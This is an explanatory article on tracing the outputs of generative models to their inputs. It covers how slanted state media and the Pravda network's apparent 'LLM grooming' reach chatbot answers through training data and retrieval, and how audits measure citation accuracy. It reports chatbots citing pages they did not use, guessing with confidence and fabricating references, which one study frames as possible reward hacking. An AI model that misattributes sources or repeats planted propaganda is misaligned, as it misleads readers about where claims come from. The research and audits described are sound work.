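# Tracing the outputs of generative models to their inputs

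## What goes into a generated answer, and what its reader sees

A generative model is a computer system that learns patterns from a large collection of text, images or other material and produces new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which generate text. They usually answer a question with a few fluent paragraphs, sometimes with links. The answer may reflect an article in the training data, instructions from the company that runs the service, a web page the software has just fetched, or the wording of the question, but the text rarely shows which.

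Provenance is the record or history of where an output, or the material behind it, came from. Newspaper readers get part of it from a byline and a publisher's name. Generated answers mostly lack such cues, so researchers have had to devise methods for reconstructing the information the cues would have provided.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare name may take several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. It stops when the pick is a special end marker. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

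p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The probabilities come from the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers set during training, and from the tokens already in the sequence. The procedure does not look up facts in a store of documents. When a model writes a citation mark such as "[2]" in its answer, it generates the mark the same way it generated the words before it.

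Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, a survey of tracing methods, write the probability of an answer y as P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). Here x is the user's prompt, E is external material such as retrieved documents or tool results, M is the model, T is the training data and θ stands for the parameters. For the purpose of tracing slant it helps to divide the inputs a little more finely:

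- Training data, the text from which the model learned its parameters.
- Post-training, a later stage that uses examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model answers.
- The system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator, usually out of the user's sight.
- Retrieved pages, which the software fetches at the time of the question.
- Tool results, such as the output of a calculator or a database query.
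- The user's question, with whatever it takes for granted. "Why did the policy fail?" already asserts that the policy failed.

The last four make up the context, which is the model's whole input when it answers. The model receives them as one long sequence of tokens. Developers insert markers to separate their instructions from the user's words, but the model can use the entire sequence to generate each new token.

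### Where source information drops out

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The model processes text in chunks, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens that really came next become more probable. Every document adjusts the same shared parameters. At the end no part of the model belongs to a particular newspaper or website, and the process leaves no list of which documents moved which numbers. (Influence functions are an attempt to estimate this afterwards.)

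Training data often does not identify the source of each document. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a study of what changes when trainers add information about each document, describes standard pretraining as putting only a start marker before the text. A page may mention its publisher in its text, but its web address is not added. Some trainers do add the address. The recipe in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts it before each document for the first 90% of training and omits it for the last 10%, because models trained only on text with addresses did worse when people used them without addresses. The recipe was meant to speed up learning and does not train the model to name its sources.

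In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn to cite its training documents, using 100,000 synthetic documents built from the biographies of invented people. They gave each document an identifier, continued a model's pretraining on the labelled text, and then trained it to answer questions and add the identifier of the supporting document. The model could then cite, reasonably well, documents that had not featured in the question-and-answer stage. Trainers normally pack several documents into one sequence to make full use of their hardware, but the model attached identifiers to the wrong facts unless the researchers stopped it from connecting neighbouring documents. They also had to show the model several shuffled versions of documents. The results suggest that a model can retain source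 labels added to its training text, at least in a small and tidy corpus where, very unlike on the web, each fact appears in exactly one document.

Post-training removes a different kind of clue, the style of the source. A press release, a forum post and a medical textbook sound different, and people use the difference to decide how far to trust each one. Developers train chatbots to write in one even, helpful register, so a claim learned from any of the three comes out in that register. Brandon Stewart, a Princeton sociologist who helped study state media in training data, says in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that language models "separate the message from the messenger".

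Even when source information reaches the context, a model can misreport it. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests models as research agents, which gather material and pass it on over several steps. In one task, the model labels each source in a chain by type. Four models labeled every source correctly. Others labeled relayed reports as first-hand testimony, while some small open models made the opposite error and labeled nearly everything hearsay.

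### Why answers sound sure

A chatbot could say "I don't know" in the same even tone it uses for its answers, but often it doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the best-known explanation. It compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from guessing and zero from leaving a blank, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten widely used language model tests examined in the paper, nine grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so if this argument is right, they end up selecting for guessing.

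*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

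The first part of the argument explains where the wrong guesses come from. Even if the training data contain no errors, a model trained on them will lack the facts they leave out, and it will have learned what a birthday looks like well enough to make up a plausible one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the rate of such falsehoods after pretraining is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, we should expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. The capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. This bound applies to the model before post-training, which can in principle teach it to abstain. The point about grading is meant to explain why post-training has not fully done so.

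Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points and "I don't know" scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, an error loses three points. The *Nature* article tests the idea with a simple safeguard: a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models tested (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 0.71 to 0.61), so a developer watching the headline score would have left it out. When the rule was stated and the safeguard adapted to it, scores rose for all four. The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of three and nine points, each model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have done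 better by never answering.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests this account by changing the reward directly. It trained two small models with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for anything else. Both models stopped answering "I don't know", as the account predicts, but their error rates moved in opposite directions. On NaturalQuestions, a standard set of factual questions, wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 55.3% to 43.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The likely reason is that Qwen had been abstaining on 32.5% of questions and Llama on only 6.0%, so Llama had few abstentions to turn into wrong guesses. The training also improved Llama's recall.

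Invented references are a sharper test because they present a guess as evidence. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve versions of openly available models from before and after post-training. Fabrication rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it, and asking for citations raised it further in the post-trained versions. But Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it was not. Training to follow instructions could explain the result as well as reward hacking does, because a model trained that way supplies references when someone asks for them.

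The formal argument shows that under right-or-wrong grading, giving some answer beats giving none, but it does not explain why models sound certain when they guess. Many graders would also mark "probably September 30" as correct, so the argument does not show that "September 30" scores better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a plausible cause for the confident tone. The people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the reward model trained on their ratings learns the same preference.

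### Support and dependence

Retrieval-augmented generation helps with facts that the model never learned. The software turns the question into a search, fetches some documents, places them in the context and has the model answer with citations. The reader can then open the cited page. Kalai and colleagues point out, however, that the incentive to guess remains whenever the search doesn't turn up a confident answer.

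A citation establishes less than it appears to. A source may support a statement in an answer, or the answer may depend on the source, meaning that it would have been different without it. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named these relations corroborative and contributive attribution, respectively, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, after noticing that two fields of research were using "attribution" for both.

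*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The model's parameters already make "Berlin" by far the most probable answer, and the model cites a retrieved page that happens to state that Berlin is the capital. The citation is correct and will satisfy a reader who checks it, but the page may have had no effect on the answer. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and causally affected it.

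The mistake is harmless in the Berlin example. It matters more when the model learned a claim from a slanted source and then cites a respectable page that agrees, because the reader credits the respectable page and doesn't see the slanted source. A statement can also depend on a page that doesn't support it, as happens when the model misreads the page.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often models answer from memory and cite a source anyway. They changed a fact, typically a date, throughout the retrieved passages, asked the question again, and checked whether the model gave the altered fact, which showed it was using the passages, or the original, which showed it was using its memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100%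 of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

An automatic support checker did no better than chance at identifying these claims. The checker's weakness must be part of the reason, since the edited passages contradicted the claims. But even a perfect checker would pass such claims if the pages were unedited, because the pages would support them.

The percentages show which input determines the answer when memory and page disagree, which is only partial evidence of what happens when they agree. When they agree, either alone might have produced the answer, so removing one would not change it. Changing the date makes it possible to tell which input was used, but it also creates a conflict that was absent in the ordinary case. The result also depends on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share answered from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years from the true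 one and 16.3% when it was more than a century away.

### One question, followed through

Suppose a traveller types "Why is the tap water in Lisbon unsafe to drink?" into a travel website's chatbot. The water is safe. The traveller can see the question but may not notice that it contains a claim.

The website's system prompt, which the traveller doesn't see, comes before the question. It might include instructions to keep answers short and to mention the filter bottles that the site sells. Next the model writes a search query, perhaps "Lisbon tap water unsafe reasons", which carries the mistaken assumption into the search. Some products display the query, but many do not. The search returns five pages, including one from the water company and one from a seller of filters. If the answer cites two, the traveller can open them, but probably can't tell what the other three contained or why the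 search engine ranked these five first. The model may also call a tool that returns the latest water-quality readings. The traveller might see a brief notice that the system checked some data, or nothing at all.

The training data influence the answer throughout. They may include years of forum posts about the taste of chlorine, and a sentence based entirely on those posts looks exactly like one taken from the water company's page. Post-training sets the tone and influences whether the model challenges the question or goes along with it. The answer might read, "Lisbon's tap water meets safety standards, but many visitors prefer to filter it [2]." Both halves could be true, and page 2 could support them, but the traveller still can't know whether the second half came from the filter seller, the forum posts, the website's instructions or the wording of the question.

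Image generators take in much the same inputs. Some produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, as a language model does with text, while many others start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the prompt. Their training data are largely captioned pictures. Some services also rewrite the user's prompt before the model receives it, which acts as another hidden instruction. The finished picture normally has no citations and contains few explicit claims that a source could support. Questions about an image's origin are therefore mostly about dependence, such as whether the image would have looked different if a certain artist's work had been missing from the training data.

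## How slanted sources reach the answers of chatbots

Slanted political material can reach a chatbot's answer through training or through retrieval. Reports often mix up the two routes, though they call for different remedies. A company can block a website from its search tool at any time, but it cannot easily remove what a model has learned from that site.

The most thorough work on training comes from Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* article *State media control influences large language models*. They argue that a government that controls its press also shapes, perhaps unintentionally, the text that foreign companies' models learn from. Outsiders can't test this directly by retraining ChatGPT without any state media and comparing the answers, so the team ran six smaller studies, five of them about China. They say that no single study is decisive.

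### State media in the training data

Chinese newspapers print many articles that the Communist Party's Publicity Department has scripted. The team had about 530,000 of these from earlier research and added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call the combined collection state-coordinated media. In the first study, they searched for wording from this collection in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

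The researchers scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by the share of five-word sequences the two had in common, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs just above that cut-off, and one saw signs of copying in 86% of pairs and the other in 95%. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword, while for documents about football or the weather it was close to the average.

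The article reports that documents with text matching state media were about 41 times as numerous as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The team identified the Wikipedia documents by web address, so the count excludes Wikipedia text copied to other sites. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way as state media's, the ratio was about 12, which is still large.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The sites with the most matches included a biotech company and a page for reading novels. Most matches shared passages, not whole articles, so official phrasing seems to have spread widely across the Chinese web. A developer who filtered out official websites would leave most of that phrasing in the data. But the search covers only one open dataset. It cannot show that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the same documents, or that the documents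 changed any answer.

Neither company publishes its training data, so the second study looked for traces of state media in their models' output. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web text. They gave five commercial models the first half of each phrase and counted the phrase as memorised if the model's continuation was close to the real ending. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, at least as many as they completed from the other text. One model exactly completed a phrase containing the party's "four consciousnesses", "four confidences" and "two upholds".

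Models can reproduce only a small part of their training data, so these rates are good evidence that the wording was in that data. They are weaker evidence about where the wording came from, because a party slogan may appear on a critic's blog as readily as in a party newspaper. The team also tested three-sentence passages picked at random from heavily reprinted scripted articles, and the models reproduced some of those too. The quoting of slogans explains that result less well.

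### Adding scripted news to a model

The causal argument rests mostly on the third study, the only one in which the team changed the training data. They took Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta trained on very little Chinese, and continued pretraining three copies of it on different Chinese documents. They trained one copy on scripted news and another on unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length. They trained the last on general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, excluding any that resembled state-coordinated media. They then gave all three copies the same short post-training in English so that they could answer questions.

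GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a model not trained on the Chinese documents. It rated the answers of the copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles as more favourable to the Chinese government nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This percentage measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, but some of the changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country, while the copy trained on general web pages still answered that it is autocratic.

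All three sets of documents moved the answers in the government's favour, so part of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. Scripted news moved them most. The comparison with unscripted news is the informative one, because both come from a press that the state controls and cover similar subjects. (The topic categories were broad, "business and finance" for example, so the match is rough.)

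The experiment probably overstates the effect on a commercial model. Text tends to influence a model more when it comes late in training, and here the Chinese articles came at the very end of pretraining, whereas a commercial developer would mix them in with trillions of other tokens. The team repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with similar results, but that doesn't address the order of training. They have shown that this kind of text can shift a model's answers in this direction, but how far it has shifted ChatGPT's answers is unknown.

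The shift was largest when the team asked questions in Chinese. It was also marked in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share some tokens with Chinese, and it was smaller in English. This difference gave the team a way to look for the same effect in commercial models. If those models have learned from similar text, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

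### The same question in Chinese and English

The fourth study tested this prediction, first with human judges. GPT-3.5 answered 70 questions about China's leaders and institutions in both languages, and the team translated the answers so that both answers in each pair were in the same language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer came from which prompt, chose the answer in each pair that was more favourable to its subject. They picked the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. They did so 52.8% of the time for questions about other countries, about what they would get by guessing.

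A larger version used 828 questions about six countries, with a language model as the judge. On China, the judge rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favorable 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. For several models, answers in Chinese were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea. Because a model used as a judge may have its own slants, the team corrected the results with a sample of human labels, which barely changed them.

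Researchers' questions, such as "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", may differ from what people ask, so the fifth study used 822 real prompts from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mention Xi or the Communist Party, and the gap remained. The team estimates that only 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In nearly half of those, the user asks the chatbot to write something, such as a school essay, so any slant may reach readers who never used the chatbot.

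These comparisons show that the gap exists in products people used, but not what causes it, since a model's answers in two languages can differ for many reasons.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds outside China. The team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because the local press is likely to supply much of the training text in that language. They asked roughly 134 questions per country, in both the national language and English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom scores. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were about equally favourable, or the local ones were slightly more critical.

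This result is a correlation, because nobody can assign press freedom to countries at random. Countries with a controlled press may also be poorer, put less text online, or have different habits of writing about the state, and any of these might affect the answers. The team ruled out harsh English-language coverage of unfree countries as the explanation, because the pattern survived when they used Spanish as the comparison language, and for three of the four models when they used Chinese. They also ruled out the possibility that everything sounds kinder in certain languages, because questions about the United States in the same languages did not generally show the pattern.

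The training experiment demonstrates a mechanism that would produce such a correlation. The country result alone could have many causes, but researchers have now seen state media have this effect in at least one model and one language. How much of the correlation it explains remains unknown. The team also has no equivalent of the CulturaX search for the 37 countries. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, should make such a search possible elsewhere.

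### Other explanations for the gap

Post-training might account for some of the gap. If developers do most of it in English, a model may learn to give balanced answers in English but only partly transfer this to Chinese. The study offers some support for this, since the scripted news had a smaller effect on Llama's answers when the post-training examples were translated into Chinese. The two explanations are compatible, because a model may pick up a slant from its training text and keep it if there is little post-training in that language.

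Another possible explanation, that models adapt to their audience, is harder to rule out. Most people who write in Chinese live in China, and a model might learn to give them an account of their government that it predicts they will like. This would produce the gap in the audits, and it would also produce the country pattern if people in less free countries tend to expect, or at least publicly approve of, more favorable accounts of their rulers. The check with questions about the United States doesn't help here, because a model that adapted in this way would describe only the audience's own country more favorably.

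The training experiment rules out adaptation to the reader as the reason scripted news moved the answers more than unscripted news did, because every copy of Llama received the same questions in the same language after the same post-training. Such adaptation could still explain part of the gap in ChatGPT or Claude. The audits changed the language without stating who the reader was. A direct test would keep the language fixed and change the stated reader, for example by asking in English on behalf of a student in Beijing.

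A side study of childhood vaccines illustrates the difficulty. Waight and colleagues asked models in many languages when a child should receive a given dose, and looked at cases where the country's official schedule differs from the American one. They estimate that GPT-4o gave the country's own timing 8% of the time when 60% of a language's speakers live in that country, and 16.8% of the time when 98% do. Official text that dominates a language may explain the difference. But a parent who asks in Finnish probably wants the Finnish schedule, so this behaviour could be useful adaptation.

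The experiment with Llama could also understate the influence of media control as a whole. Governments control the press by deleting criticism as well as by writing articles, but the experiment only added articles. It therefore leaves out any effect that censorship has on a model by making opposing views scarcer.

Together, the studies make a good case that state media has some influence on chatbots' answers through training. The article reasonably calls this the explanation that best fits all six results, but none of them measures how much of the gap it accounts for.

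### The same tests on newer models

The original audits ran between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that companies have since largely retired. Messing, a co-author of the article, built a companion website that repeats several of the studies on models available around the time of publication. For the site's *Model Audit* page, the team put the 828 questions to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had a panel of six models judge the answers. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries (the original 37 and China), Messing reports that local-language answers tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would put every country on a straight line. This is a strong correlation, but the earlier objections about cause apply to it equally.

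The new tests differ from the old ones in several ways. *Model Audit* leaves out any question that a model refused in either language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions. The refusals are unlikely to be random, so its score describes only the questions it answered in both languages. In *Memorization Evidence*, newer models complete more of the state phrases than older ones did. For the newer models, the team looked for the best match anywhere in the continuation instead of only at its start, and allowed up to 256 tokens instead of 64. A longer text has more places where a match can occur, so the method may explain some of the increase. It should matter less when state phrases are compared with ordinary web text within one model, and in that comparison the state phrases still score as high or higher.

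The replication also showed that comparing a model's answers across languages can miss slant that appears in both. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, had a small gap between languages on China (59%, where 50% means no gap) because its English answers were already strongly favourable. A developer could therefore close the gap without making the answers less slanted. *Cross-Model Audit* deals with this by comparing different models in the same language, and on that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and English.

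### The Pravda network

State media can affect chatbots' answers even if the government behind it never intended this. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* (2026), the same team writes that it has no evidence of governments deliberately trying to influence models in the past, though it expects them to try. Many analysts think Russia already has. The Pravda network, a group of some 150 websites run from Moscow, spreads pro-Kremlin stories. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to an American Sunlight Project count cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Yet some of its pages attract only about 1,000 visitors a month, DW reports. Publishing so much text for so few readers suggests that the network is writing for software, a tactic called "LLM grooming".

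In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.5% of answers, debunked it in 48.2% and did neither in 18.2%. The first figure became famous, usually as "33%". It covers only answers to questions about these claims, so it is little guide to how often an ordinary user would encounter one. It also doesn't show that the chatbots got the claims from Pravda. Another Russian outlet may have carried the same story, or the chatbot may have accepted the premise of a question that assumed the claim was true.

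Meduza (2025) reported that the network's articles had entered the chatbots' training data. A test of answers alone can't establish that, because a chatbot with web search can repeat an article published long after its training ended. To tell whether a claim came from training or from search, a tester would have to ask again with search switched off and see whether the chatbot still repeats the claim.

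*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) checks NewsGuard's conclusion. It criticises NewsGuard's report for withholding the full prompts and coding rules, for using obscure prompts meant to evade safety filters, and for combining claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as false. The last criticism seems to conflict with the published breakdown, which counts debunkings separately, but without the coding rules outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard classified unclear cases.

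Their own audit put 13 English prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, from Manchester and from Bern, four times in each place. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Gemini gave 14 of these, a rate of 13.5% in both cities. Thirty-four answers (8%) linked to a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot, but only four used the link to support the false claim. Most of the others warned the reader in some way, but about a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it undeserved credibility.

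The links appeared almost entirely in answers to narrow prompts, such as those about details of alleged biological laboratories in Armenia that only Pravda had covered. Prompts about widely debunked claims hardly ever produced them. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is data voids, topics on which good sources have published little or nothing. A search on such a topic returns whatever is there. They reason that if grooming had worked, links to Pravda should have turned up across all kinds of prompts.

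That inference is premature. The shortage of good sources explains how the material gets through, but not whether somebody put it there for that purpose. Someone who wants to plant a story would benefit from choosing a subject that nobody else covers, or inventing one, and this would produce exactly the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues note that people can create data voids deliberately. Their audit does support the more modest and useful point that chatbots seldom use Pravda when better coverage exists. With 13 prompts, all in English, it can't support much more. Because it tested live chatbots with search access, it also offers little evidence either way about training.

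### Pravda pages in a training archive

*Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), looked more directly at training by searching Common Crawl for the network's pages. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny fraction of Common Crawl's monthly releases, which contain about two billion items each, but the articles could have more influence on subjects that few others write about.

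A model hasn't necessarily learned from a page in Common Crawl, because developers filter and deduplicate the text before training. DFRLab therefore gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model without post-training, the opening of known articles to see if it would continue them. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not cover Pravda. But the model did continue a January 2023 article about biological laboratories in Ukraine from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and reproduced it almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

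DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any text from "Reliable Russian News", part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. For Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, Common Crawl had saved most article pages without their text, because the pages load it with a script that Common Crawl's software doesn't run. Press releases on the same network used plain pages, and the model could reproduce one of them.

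DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The evidence is good for RT, but for Pravda it shows only that the material is in a source many developers use. A model can also recite an article without adopting its view, and DFRLab did not test whether the model's answers about Ukraine had changed. DFRLab's claim that only a full retraining can repair a model seems too strong, because post-training in Chinese weakened but did not remove the effect of scripted news in Waight and colleagues' experiment.

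### Slanted pages fetched at the time of the question

More recent evidence on the sources that chatbots cite comes from a July 2026 report by Demos, a British think tank, which Nilsson-Julien describes in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The outlet is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine processes dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five companies' models about them in English, German and French.

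In 16.6% of answers, the models endorsed the outlet's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. In another 30.9%, they discussed the topic without telling the reader about the sanctioned source, and in 52% they rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the outlet favourably at least once. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished product. These are fair points about what consumers see, since a finished product may add instructions, search settings and filters.

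NewsGuard's 33%, the Harvard journal's 5% and Demos's 16.6% neither form a trend nor contradict one another, because each depends on which claims the testers chose, how they phrased the prompts and what they counted as a failure. Demos, for example, counted a failure when a chatbot treated a claim as debatable, which is a lower bar than repeating it as fact.

Good reporting may also exist but be inaccessible to chatbots. A memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington (FDD, 2026) points out that prominent Western newspapers often charge for access while state media is free, and that most major ones block AI companies' crawlers. Chatbots therefore often send readers to state media. In effect, paywalls create a data void on subjects that journalists have covered well. Chatbots also use different search tools (Claude uses Brave's and Gemini uses Google's), so two chatbots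 may find different pages for the same question.

Retrieval can produce a language gap much like the one in Waight and colleagues' audits. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on false claims that favour Beijing, and eight were far more likely to repeat them in Mandarin than in English. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Mistral's assistant found no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said that they had and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. The most likely explanation is that the Mandarin question led to a Mandarin search, which found Xinhua. But training may also have made the model more likely to accept the claim in Mandarin, and we can't tell from the citation which mattered more.

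## Audits of the citations in AI search answers

Anyone can open a page that a chatbot cites and check whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Researchers have done this for many citations from AI search products such as Perplexity, Copilot and the search modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. Their audits show how often the cited pages support the answers, but they can't determine what shaped an answer.

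### Recall and precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later audits use in some form. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Every sentence about the outside world counts as one statement, however obvious it seems.

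Suppose someone asks about visiting a certain lighthouse (an invented one) and gets an answer of five sentences.

| Sentence | Cites | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lighthouse dates from 1871. | Page 1 | The year |
| 2. It is 38 metres tall and opens on Sundays. | Pages 2 and 3 | Page 2 has only the height, page 3 only the opening day |
| 3. It was the first in the country with electric light. | Page 1 | Nothing about electric light |
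| 4. Most visitors find the climb easy. | None | |
| 5. A ticket costs £6. | Pages 4 and 5 | Page 4 has the price, page 5 describes another lighthouse |

Sentences 1, 2 and 5 have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Page 1 supports sentence 1 but not sentence 3. Sentence 5 cites pages 4 and 5, but only page 4 supports it. Pages 2 and 3 each support half of sentence 2. Liu and colleagues count both of those citations as correct because the pages together support the whole sentence and neither does so alone. Four of the six citations are therefore correct, and precision is 4/6, or 67%.

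An engine that cited every page on the web after every sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one that attached a single sound citation to a long answer would have perfect precision but low recall. Some audits therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of the two, which is 63% here. All three measure whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether the answer is true, so sentence 1 still passes if it repeats a wrong year from page 1.

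In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat, and 34 people judged the answers. Citation recall averaged 51.5% and citation precision 74.5%. YouChat's recall of 11.1% greatly lowered the average, since the other three scored between 58.7% and 68.7%. The judges also rated how helpful each answer seemed before they saw its citations, and the answers that seemed more helpful tended to have worse citations. Liu and colleagues suspect that the engines with good citations copied closely from web pages, which made their answers easy to verify but sometimes stilted or off the point.

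### DeepTRACE

Many AI search products have since added a "deep research" mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited both AI search and deep research products as they stood on 27 August 2025. They began with 16 common failures that users had identified in an earlier study and turned most of them into eight automatic measures. Their 303 questions include 168 on debated issues, drawn from the website ProCon, and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. Scripts typed each question into nine public products and saved the answer, its citations and its list of sources.

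GPT-5 then split each answer into sentences and marked each one as relevant to the question or as filler. For the debate questions, it also labelled each sentence as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral toward the view implied in the question, and rated from 1 to 5 how confidently the answer was worded. Another tool downloaded the text of the sources. About 15% of the links failed, and the team left those sources out.

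The results for each answer go into two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The citation matrix, C, has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. The support matrix, S, has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement, even if the answer doesn't cite it there. Multiplying the grids cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation is accurate, which gives two scores:

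citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

Accuracy is close to Liu and colleagues' precision. Thoroughness is the share of supporting source-statement links that the answer cites. In the article's example, an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and there are ten supporting links, so its accuracy is 4/7 and its thoroughness is 4/10.

A relevant statement counts as unsupported if its row in the support matrix is empty. This test can be more lenient than recall. For example, sentence 4 of the lighthouse answer fails on recall because it cites nothing, but it would pass here if any of the five pages called the climb easy. The test can also be stricter, because GPT-5 compares a statement with one page at a time and so does not detect that pages 2 and 3 together support sentence 2.

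| Product | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers | Unsupported statements | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
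| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 16.4% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

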